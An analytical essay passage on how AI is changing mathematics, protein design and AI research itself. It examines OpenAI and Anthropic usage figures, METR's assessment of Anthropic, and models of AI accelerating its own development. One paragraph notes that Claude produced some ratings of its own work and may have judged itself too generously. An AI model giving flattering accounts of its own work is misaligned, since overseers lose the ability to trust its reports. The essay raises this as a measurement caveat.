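Explaining the proofs looks like more secure work for now. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results by how well mathematicians had "digested" them, and put the Riemann proof last. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that people will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. Experts did this on a smaller scale in October, when they worked out the ideas behind an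 AI proof that the zeros all lie within a certain distance of the line, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

De Toffoli and Duede (2026) go further in *After Math*, arguing that a proof nobody understands doesn't solve the problem at all. They separate a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives mathematicians ideas they can use elsewhere. Mathematicians used to produce both together, because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. De Toffoli and Duede reject the comparison with chess, where the aim is to win, because finding answers is only part of the aim of mathematics.

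Mathematicians also complain that AI companies leave the explaining to others. *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026) argues that whoever proves a theorem should say which steps are new and credit old ideas, and that OpenAI's October papers failed to do this. Mathematicians then have more work to do, which they may not be paid for. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have received. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that producing mathematics may stop being the bottleneck.

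These arguments give good reason to think that people will go on doing mathematics, but weaker reason to think that universities will need as many mathematicians. If the goal is human understanding, some people must do the understanding, just as people have to play human chess. But they could learn from explanations that an AI wrote. AI would only have to become as good at exposition as it now is at proof, and nothing in the record since 2024 suggests this is especially hard.

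Posing new questions might remain human work for longer. *The Month AI Conquered Math*, published by The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company's Astra model wasn't building new branches of mathematics. The famous problems that AI has solved so far give little evidence about whether it can pose good questions, because people had already identified those problems as worth solving.

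### Proteins that still need a laboratory

Somebody usually has to make a new protein to find out whether it works, whereas a computer can check a proof. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding across five targets, the molecules the proteins were meant to attach to. Specialised biology models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to a UA.News (2026) summary of a report in *Nature*.

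An 11% success rate is more useful than it sounds. If each design succeeds independently, 20 designs give a 90% chance of at least one that binds:

1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.90

Doubling the success rate to 22% would cut the number of designs needed from 20 to about ten. But laboratories often make and test many designs at once, so halving the number may save a lot of money but little time. Even a perfect design method would need one round of testing to show that it was perfect, and binding is only the first of many things a useful drug must do.

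This slows the replacement of the whole research process. Like the bottlenecks in the previous section, though, the slow step doesn't necessarily require a scientist. The protein result also doesn't show much displacement of people, because GPT-6 took on work that scientists usually give to specialised biology models.

### When a person makes the team worse

The chess teams of 2005 beat both grandmasters and engines, but their success was not typical of people working with AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

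Within this average, the combination tended to beat both the person and the AI when the person was better at the task, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. One likely reason is that a person who is good at a task can also tell when to ignore the AI's advice, while a weaker one overrules good advice and accepts bad advice. A small improvement in the AI could therefore turn a helpful human partner into a harmful one, if the person keeps the final say and doesn't learn when to defer to the AI.

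Most of these experiments involved decisions, such as classifying an image or judging whether a review was fake. Teams did relatively better when they had to create something. A research project also lets people divide up the work, so a mathematician can choose the problem without overruling any step of the proof. The AI in these experiments is now years out of date, and the results are better evidence of when teams fail than of how often today's teams fail.

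### How long a partnership lasts

In both chess and mathematics, people moved from producing the answers to managing the machines that produced them. Computers can also check results inexpensively in both fields, so developers can train an AI on far more attempts than any laboratory could test. This may explain why AI advanced so much faster in mathematical proof than in biology, and it suggests that people and machines will work together for longer in fields where checking is slow or expensive.

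However, the chess record doesn't give a single figure for how long the partnership between people and programs lasted. Counting from Deep Blue's victory in 1997, it lasted 11 years if the 2008 tournaments are the last good evidence that people helped, 17 years if the 2014 event counts, and less than 27 years under any interpretation. Counting from 1978, when programs first threatened masters, adds 19 years.

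Mathematics and biology can't narrow the estimate of how long human-AI partnerships last, because theirs haven't ended. About six months have passed since the first important AI proof, which sets a minimum for mathematics but no maximum. Averaging only the finished cases would give too short an estimate, because it would leave out every partnership that is still going. Even a precise figure for chess would be a poor guide to a field where AI improves at a different speed. Chess engines took almost three decades to gain their present lead, while AI went from its first important proof to the Riemann hypothesis in exactly six months.

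## What AI laboratories' own records show about help and replacement

AI companies can closely track how people and AI work together because coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) leave a record of nearly everything they do. OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures from such records in 2026. The figures show agents doing a large and growing amount of work, mostly under human direction. But the companies chose what to measure and often relied on AI to measure it.

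### Hours, dollars and colleagues

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday put in by people in its research organisation, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than the people worked. By October, the agents averaged 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

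These figures measure only the time agents spend running, so they don't show that each researcher gained the equivalent of three, and then nearly six, extra colleagues. An agent that works all night on a bad idea adds far more to the total than one that fixes an important bug in five minutes. Fortune (2026) nevertheless presented the 3.1 figure as a striking detail of how AI is accelerating OpenAI's research.

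Other measures of use have grown even faster. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used over $600 of AI a day in mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and $2,400 a day in October. Use therefore doubled about once a month, in line with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Some of the rise may come from researchers switching to more expensive models. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the median OpenAI researcher also generated more than 50 times as many output tokens (the fragments of text that a model writes) in June 2026 as in November 2025. For the company's legal staff, the increase was 13-fold. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up by less than such measures suggest.

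A survey question leads to a lower figure. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, so the agents multiply each person's work by 100/60, or about 1.7. The question was hypothetical, but 1.7 is probably closer to the agents' real value than 50 is.

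### Success on delegated tasks

For its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier review records of agents' work, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. The company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Agents' success rate generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

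The November report, which used an updated method, counts only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The first two rows of the table give its estimates. The last two rows give rough time horizons calculated from those estimates, using the same kind of logistic curve as METR and placing each group of tasks at the geometric midpoint of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
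|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's recent trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% figures are unreliable because they lie well outside the range of the data. If success on the longer tasks in October had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16.

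Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of those involving writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. A laboratory could hand over most of its monitoring work while still needing engineers to write inference and serving code.

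### Researchers choose what to delegate

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents between March and October. Such a change could, in principle, account for the whole improvement.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and never improves. If 26% of the tasks that researchers delegate are easy, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what the agent is good at and raise the easy share to 72%, the rate rises to 46%.

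The bias can also go the other way. Suppose the agent improves to 80% on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones, and researchers respond by trusting it with harder work. If the easy share falls from 80% to 20%, the overall success rate drops from 50% to 40%, although the agent has become much better at both kinds of task.

The September report gives some reason to expect this second pattern, since it found that researchers were delegating more high-level work and longer tasks as the year went on. Sorting tasks by length only partly solves the problem, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI could measure the effect by giving a sample of October's tasks to the models it had in March. Because the tasks would be the same, any difference in success would come from the models.

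Even that test would cover only the tasks researchers thought worth delegating. A success rate of 46% on those tasks doesn't mean that agents could do 46% of all two-to-four-hour research tasks, because researchers presumably keep back many tasks they expect an agent to fail.

### What Anthropic means by "led"

In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers still direct and review what Claude writes, so this figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the work.

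Anthropic's other measure, which is more relevant to replacement, is the share of its AI research and development work that Claude led. Anthropic estimates that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The Rundown AI explains that "led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, with a person supervising. The estimate weights tasks by human working time, so a day-long task counts for more than an hour-long one. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, fixed it and tested the fix, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

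If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no human time and AI didn't affect the rest, the bottleneck formula would give a total speedup of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Supervision takes human time, so the real gain from this part of the work is smaller. But Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, which the 26% leaves out.

Claude produced some of the ratings behind the estimate. It may be too generous in judging whether it did most of a task, or may miss work that people did away from the computer. The rise from under 1% would still be informative if this bias stayed the same from month to month, but it may not have. Independent raters could check a sample of the tasks, including what people did before and after Claude's part.

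### Experiments and the tasks people won't do without AI

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

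That trial is now a bad guide to what AI can do, because it used models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour, and many of the developers had little practice with the tools. But it remains good evidence against trusting people's impressions of how much time AI saves them. If developers thought AI had cut a task from 100 minutes to 80, and it really took 119, their estimate was off by a factor of about one and a half.

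METR started a second trial later in 2025 and reported problems with it in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took only an estimated 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. By then, some developers refused to join because they might have to work without AI, and others held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thought its estimates understated how much time AI saves.

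This bias is the opposite of the one in OpenAI's success rates, which probably overstate how well agents would do on research as a whole.

Surveys don't require taking AI away from anyone, but they rely on the same unreliable impressions. Anthropic had used a survey of its own staff to argue that its models posed little risk of automating research. In a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR criticised the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer choices. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR thought the survey showed little either way, but agreed on the basis of other evidence that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low.

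METR's own survey, in May 2026, was larger and more detailed. METR asked about the value of people's work in three ways, which can show whether the answer depends on the wording. For one of these, it also asked for estimates for March 2025 and March 2027. However, a larger sample does not correct an error that most respondents share, as the developers in the first trial did.

Outside researchers can't easily use the companies' private records to fill the gap. METR recently got unusual access to assess whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

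### How much research is in eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, the METR researcher, worked out what this would mean for research output. He assumed that people used to spend about half their time coding, that AI doesn't help with the other half, and that researchers divide their time to produce the most research.

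If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, research output is proportional to the square root of code times the square root of other work. Eight times as much code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

Surprisingly, other elasticities give nearly the same answer. Let s be how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding, σ the elasticity, V the labour uplift and M the increase in code. With coding at half of the original time, Kwa's model gives

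V = (½ × s^(σ−1) + ½)^(1/(σ−1))

M = s^σ × V^(1−σ)

If code and other research work can't easily substitute for each other, researchers spend less time coding once AI speeds it up. For code output to have risen eightfold, AI must then have made coding more than 20 times as fast. If the two substitute easily, researchers spend most of their day coding, and a fivefold speedup is enough. The two effects nearly cancel out.

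They cancel only because the increase happens to be about eightfold. In its October filing, Anthropic put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. The baseline differs slightly from the earlier one, but the table shows the model's results with the larger number.

| Elasticity σ | Coding speedup if code rises 8-fold | Uplift | Coding speedup if code rises 45-fold | Uplift |
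|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 2.7 | 550 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.8 | 45 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 23 | 12 |

At 45-fold, the uplift could be from about four to twelve. In the first row, AI would have to make coding 550 times as fast, and engineers would spend only 4% of their time on it. In the last row, they would spend 96% of their time coding, which is hard to reconcile with engineers mostly directing and reviewing. A simpler explanation is that a line of code is now worth less than before, in which case we can't calculate research output from the number of lines, whatever elasticity we use.

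Kwa had already raised this possibility about the eightfold figure. In METR's first trial, ten developers who worked both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task when they could use it. Dividing eight by his central estimate of 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much useful code, which implies an uplift of about 2.1 under the square-root rule. One of his colleagues suggested that the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value. That would imply an uplift of 1.6.

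Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions, mostly about the value of the extra code. Anthropic could help settle the disagreement by checking how much of the new code people still use a few months later, or how much they could delete without losing anything they need.

Experiments are closer to research output than code is. OpenAI's September report found that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although the company's computing power had grown too. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) reads the November charts as showing that code per contributor had risen eightfold while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. A shortage of computing power could explain the levelling off. Researchers may also be running better or larger experiments, which a count would miss.

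### Benchmark horizons and real work

Naam argues that forecasters have been using the wrong charts. He uses OpenAI's November data and figures Google published with Gemini 4 Argon to compare the horizons that benchmarks predict for AI models with those on real work inside the two companies. At 80% success, the predicted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the AI Futures Project's original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114.

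Naam puts the predicted 80% horizon of the best AI on 1 September at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI's horizon on real work and 177 times his estimate for Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. The first figure is close to the 16 minutes calculated above from OpenAI's two published success rates.

One of three objections Naam considers to his comparison is that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which he uses to predict METR horizons, may not be the ideal measure. Some error is likely, since he converts index scores into hours instead of using direct measurements. But to account for the factor of 33, which is about five doublings at five ECI points each, the conversion would have to be wrong by 25 points. That is more than the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

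Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of both companies. That would affect estimates of what the best AI can do, and Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. It would have less effect on the ratios of 33 and 41, because each compares a model's performance on real work with the prediction for the same model.

The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible, which limits the success rate any AI could reach. If 30% of the tasks that OpenAI researchers delegated had been impossible, agents would have succeeded on 66% of the feasible two-to-four-hour tasks and half of the feasible four-to-eight-hour ones. The rough 80% horizon would then rise fivefold, from 16 minutes to about 78. Impossible tasks could therefore explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it.

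Another part of the gap may arise because the two horizons are based on people with different knowledge of the project. METR times people who are new to a project. In its original study, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix the same problems. If OpenAI's time estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, a task it rates at 12 minutes could take one of METR's testers about 1 to 3.5 hours. This would reduce a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold.

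Such an adjustment would support METR's measurements more than it would support forecasts of replacement based on them. An agent has to compete with a laboratory's own staff, who know its projects, and not with newcomers. Naam's figures are good evidence that a laboratory can't leave an agent alone for a week just because the agent has a benchmark horizon of a week.

The laboratories' records are weaker evidence about how fast AI is improving. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* predicted. But giving harder work to better agents lowers the measured success rate, and 80% horizons are very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to the AI. Both problems are less severe at 50% success, and OpenAI's two published success rates imply that the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months.

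### Which work people have stopped doing

The clearest case of agents replacing people at OpenAI is in helping colleagues. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. But the team that cancelled its office hours worked on improving its systems instead, and researchers who no longer wait for help can presumably run more experiments.

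OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of the phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens. Counting tokens understates planning, because a one-page plan can lead to thousands of lines of code. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

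A test outside the companies also suggests that AI agents fall short in open-ended work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which leading agents tried to answer the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, with thousands of dollars to spend on AI models. This was closer to a real project than most benchmarks because the agents had to choose their own hypotheses and decide when to abandon them. They couldn't yet do this work, but two papers are a small sample, and the result could change with the next models.

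At OpenAI, AI agents have begun to contribute ideas as well as carry them out. Researchers interviewed by the company complained about agents' judgement and "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce important insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

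These records show AI substituting for people in troubleshooting, routine coding and much of the monitoring of training runs. They are also consistent with AI complementing the people who choose problems, design experiments and judge results, since those people now have far more help. But they don't establish this, because they don't show whether demand for those people is rising.

Hiring data would be better evidence, but little is available. According to EconoTimes, researchers' contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI, counted in workweeks, rose by 77% from January to September. OpenAI attributed this partly to new hires, so agents haven't removed its need for people in that area. But it also pointed to staff moving from other areas and to the aftermath of a July security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, which had led OpenAI to pause some training. That incident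 would have raised demand for safety researchers with or without better agents.

A more informative comparison would track hiring and pay separately for people who monitor training runs, write serving code and choose research directions. If AI complements the whole job, a laboratory should want more people to write serving code and choose research directions as agents take over monitoring. If it starts to want fewer people to choose research directions while its computing budget keeps growing, agents are probably replacing researchers rather than only automating their routine tasks.

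## How AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the transition

Much of the work that AI agents do at OpenAI and Anthropic goes into building the next AI models. Better AI can therefore speed up the development of even better AI and bring forward the date when laboratories no longer need human researchers. The size of this effect depends on how much each improvement helps researchers find the next one, and on how much harder the next one is to find.

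### When the loop speeds up

Let A be the efficiency of a company's algorithms, so that when A doubles, the company can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. A simple equation for the growth rate of A is

g = k × L^a × C^(1−a) / A^β

L is effective research labour, the number of researchers multiplied by the uplift they get from AI. C is the computing power available for experiments, and k is a constant. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour relative to experiments, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each time A doubles, the same percentage improvement takes 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as much research.

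AI progress affects its own speed because AI supplies part of the effective labour, L. Suppose each doubling of A multiplies L by 2^φ, while the number of researchers and the computing power stay the same. Then g is proportional to A^(aφ − β). Progress speeds up if aφ is greater than β, holds steady if they are equal, and slows down if aφ is smaller. The table gives an invented example of each case, with a and β both set to 0.5 and a first doubling that takes a year.

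| φ | Effective labour after each doubling of A | Length of the first four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as much | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 12, 14, 17, 20 |

AI helps researchers in all three cases. In the last one it just doesn't help enough to make up for the harder ideas.

That slowdown assumes fixed staff and computing power, but AI companies keep adding both. Suppose that before AI helped, this growth was just enough to offset the increasing difficulty, so algorithms improved at a steady rate. If AI then helps but aφ stays below β, the growth rate rises and settles at 1/(1 − aφ/β) times the old one. In the last row aφ/β is one half, so algorithms would end up improving twice as fast as before, for as long as staff and computing power kept growing. A company whose rate of progress has doubled may therefore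 be either at the start of a runaway loop or approaching a new constant rate.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether the loop has started comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training compute, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that they did not try the unreleased models themselves.

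METR compared how fast scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, rose before and after October 2025. It dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could first use it, so that the timeline could include models the company never released.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
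| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about twice, but 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's models improved on benchmarks about twice as fast in the past year as in the two years before it.

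The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Changing that assumption gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so this wider range is a better guide to what the scores can establish.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that a good part of the apparent acceleration never happened, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. But Mowshowitz points out that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that a single jump at Mythos then explains the data much less well.

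METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. If that guess is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level on the main estimate, or about 1.3 times if the true acceleration is 1.4 times.

Interviews suggest how AI might have done this. One researcher told METR that coding an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments were never run, and that with AI people test many more of their ideas. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. AI was mainly helping Anthropic's researchers rather than replacing them. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most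 important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life".

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster.

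Some of METR's conclusions are easier for readers to check than others. Readers can see that AECI scores rose faster after October 2025, and can argue about how to fit the curve, as dprkay did. But they can see hardly any of the evidence for the 80% figure, which METR called substantially uncertain. That figure should count for about as much as the considered opinion of a careful team that saw the data.

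There are some reasons to trust the team. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free tokens that it used mostly for data analysis, and it kept control of its conclusions. Mowshowitz says METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Their conclusions are more convincing because they changed their minds after seeing the data.

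But the team was not unanimous, and it depended on Anthropic for access. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and partway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Anthropic's estimates agree fairly well with METR's. In a document published in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. The agreement makes it unlikely that METR misread what Anthropic showed it, but it isn't independent confirmation because both estimates used Anthropic's data. In a separate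 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra works at METR, but she did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up human researchers much more than twofold.

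Her argument starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the increase between two models as how many times more computing power a team would have needed to match the newer model using the older one's algorithms, given about three months to adapt. A model with twice the training compute of its predecessor and algorithms twice as efficient therefore has four times the effective compute.

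Since the two factors multiply, their growth rates add. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to provide all the acceleration. If w is the share of ordinary progress that comes from algorithms, they must improve 1 + 1/w times as fast as before for total progress to double. That is 2.5 times as fast if w is two thirds and 3 times if w is a half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

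Better algorithms depend on both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra gives the two equal weight, so the speed of research is proportional to the square root of each. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast with the same computing power therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labour (2² to 3²).

Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI must keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the uplift may have to be around 10 times, meaning that people work ten times as fast at everything. Having ten times as many staff would help much less, because they would have to coordinate.

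### Testing Cotra's assumptions

The arithmetic in the first step is sound, but the result depends heavily on METR's least certain numbers. If AI raised the pace only to 1.7, algorithms need to be improving about 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast, compared with about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast if it raised the pace to 1.3.

The second step depends on the weight given to each input. With Redwood Research's weight of 0.55 for labour, Cotra's range of 4 to 9 becomes 3.5 to 7.4. With a weight of 0.3, it becomes 10 to 39. The result also depends on whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. The square-root rule assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, and the table shows the labour uplift needed at other elasticities, with the weights kept equal.

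| Elasticity | Algorithms 1.5 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | impossible | impossible |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 14 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 6.1 |

The elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power hardly matters for a speed-up of 1.5 times, but it matters a great deal for one of 3 times. At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour can double the pace if computing power stays on its previous trajectory.

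The third step depends on β and on how long the faster pace has lasted. Suppose it has lasted six months, a and β are both 0.5, and algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year. If algorithms are improving twice as fast as usual, six months adds an extra factor of √3 in efficiency, which raises the required uplift from 4 to about 7. If they are improving three times as fast, the required uplift rises from 9 to 27. Cotra's 10 is therefore reasonable, though near the low end of what her assumptions allow. The figure would be lower if AI became the main cause of the faster pace only recently, as METR's view of late 2025 suggests.

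Other estimates of uplift are much lower. In METR's May survey, the median respondent reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast, and METR gave tentative reasons to think even these figures are too high. Kwa estimated an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents at Anthropic, and Redwood Research thought an uplift of 4 from Mythos very unlikely. Anthropic employees voting with emoji in Slack in October did report that their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

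Cotra's reasoning also works in reverse, from uplift to pace. With equal weights, an uplift of 2 to 2.5 makes algorithms improve 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress, overall progress becomes 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. This is within METR's range but well below its central estimate.

One of these numbers is probably wrong. The surveys and Kwa's estimate predate the models that Anthropic used in October, so uplift may have risen a lot since. But respondents to METR's survey put it at 2 in March 2026 and expected only 2.5 by March 2027. An uplift of 10 by October would mean a fivefold rise in seven months, when they expected a rise of less than a quarter. That is possible, because people judge their own speed badly, but the mismatch is also a good reason to think that AI's contribution to the pace is somewhat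 below METR's central estimate.

### Whether experiments hold back the loop

An AI that thinks of new training methods still needs computing power to test them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. The elasticity of substitution was well above 1 when they counted all computing power for experiments equally, which means the two were good substitutes, but it was close to zero when they counted how many experiments a company could run near the scale of the largest current models.

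If the second version is right, the loop is less likely to speed up progress. When a company needs experiments at nearly full scale and the largest models keep growing, even a lot of new computing power may not let it run more of these experiments than before. Faster researchers would then spend most of their time waiting for computing power. The first version is closer to the truth if results from small models carry over to large ones, because researchers can then test hundreds of ideas with little computing power. With data from only four companies, Whitfill and Wu could not settle which version is right.

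AI can also get more from the same computing power by finding bugs before an experiment starts, stopping hopeless runs early and helping researchers choose which experiments are worth running. METR's finding is evidence against a very tight bottleneck, since at an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of AI labour could have doubled the pace of algorithmic progress. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR reported no bottlenecks that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

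This evidence is weaker if Anthropic has also been adding computing power for experiments faster than before, as Tadepalli argues. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments use computing power separately. With equal weights, each extra doubling of computing power for experiments halves the labour uplift needed. For example, if algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast, one extra doubling reduces the required uplift from about 6.3 to 3.1, which is close to Kwa's estimate.

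Grendel1209 thinks OpenAI's November data should count against METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should show a similar speedup. Instead, the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI has almost levelled off, even though researchers' use of coding tools and tokens rose by about 900% after July. But METR mainly measured how good the resulting models were, not how busy the researchers were.

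Companies that sell more AI can buy more computing power, which could ease the limit on experiments. Todd finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration occurred because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, became a larger part of the total. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so this second loop is slower than the first.

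### Waiting for training runs

Training a large model takes weeks or months, no matter how quickly researchers finish their part. Suppose a company spends two months on research for a new model and then four months training it. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks from 6 months to 4.2, and the company produces models only about 1.4 times as often.

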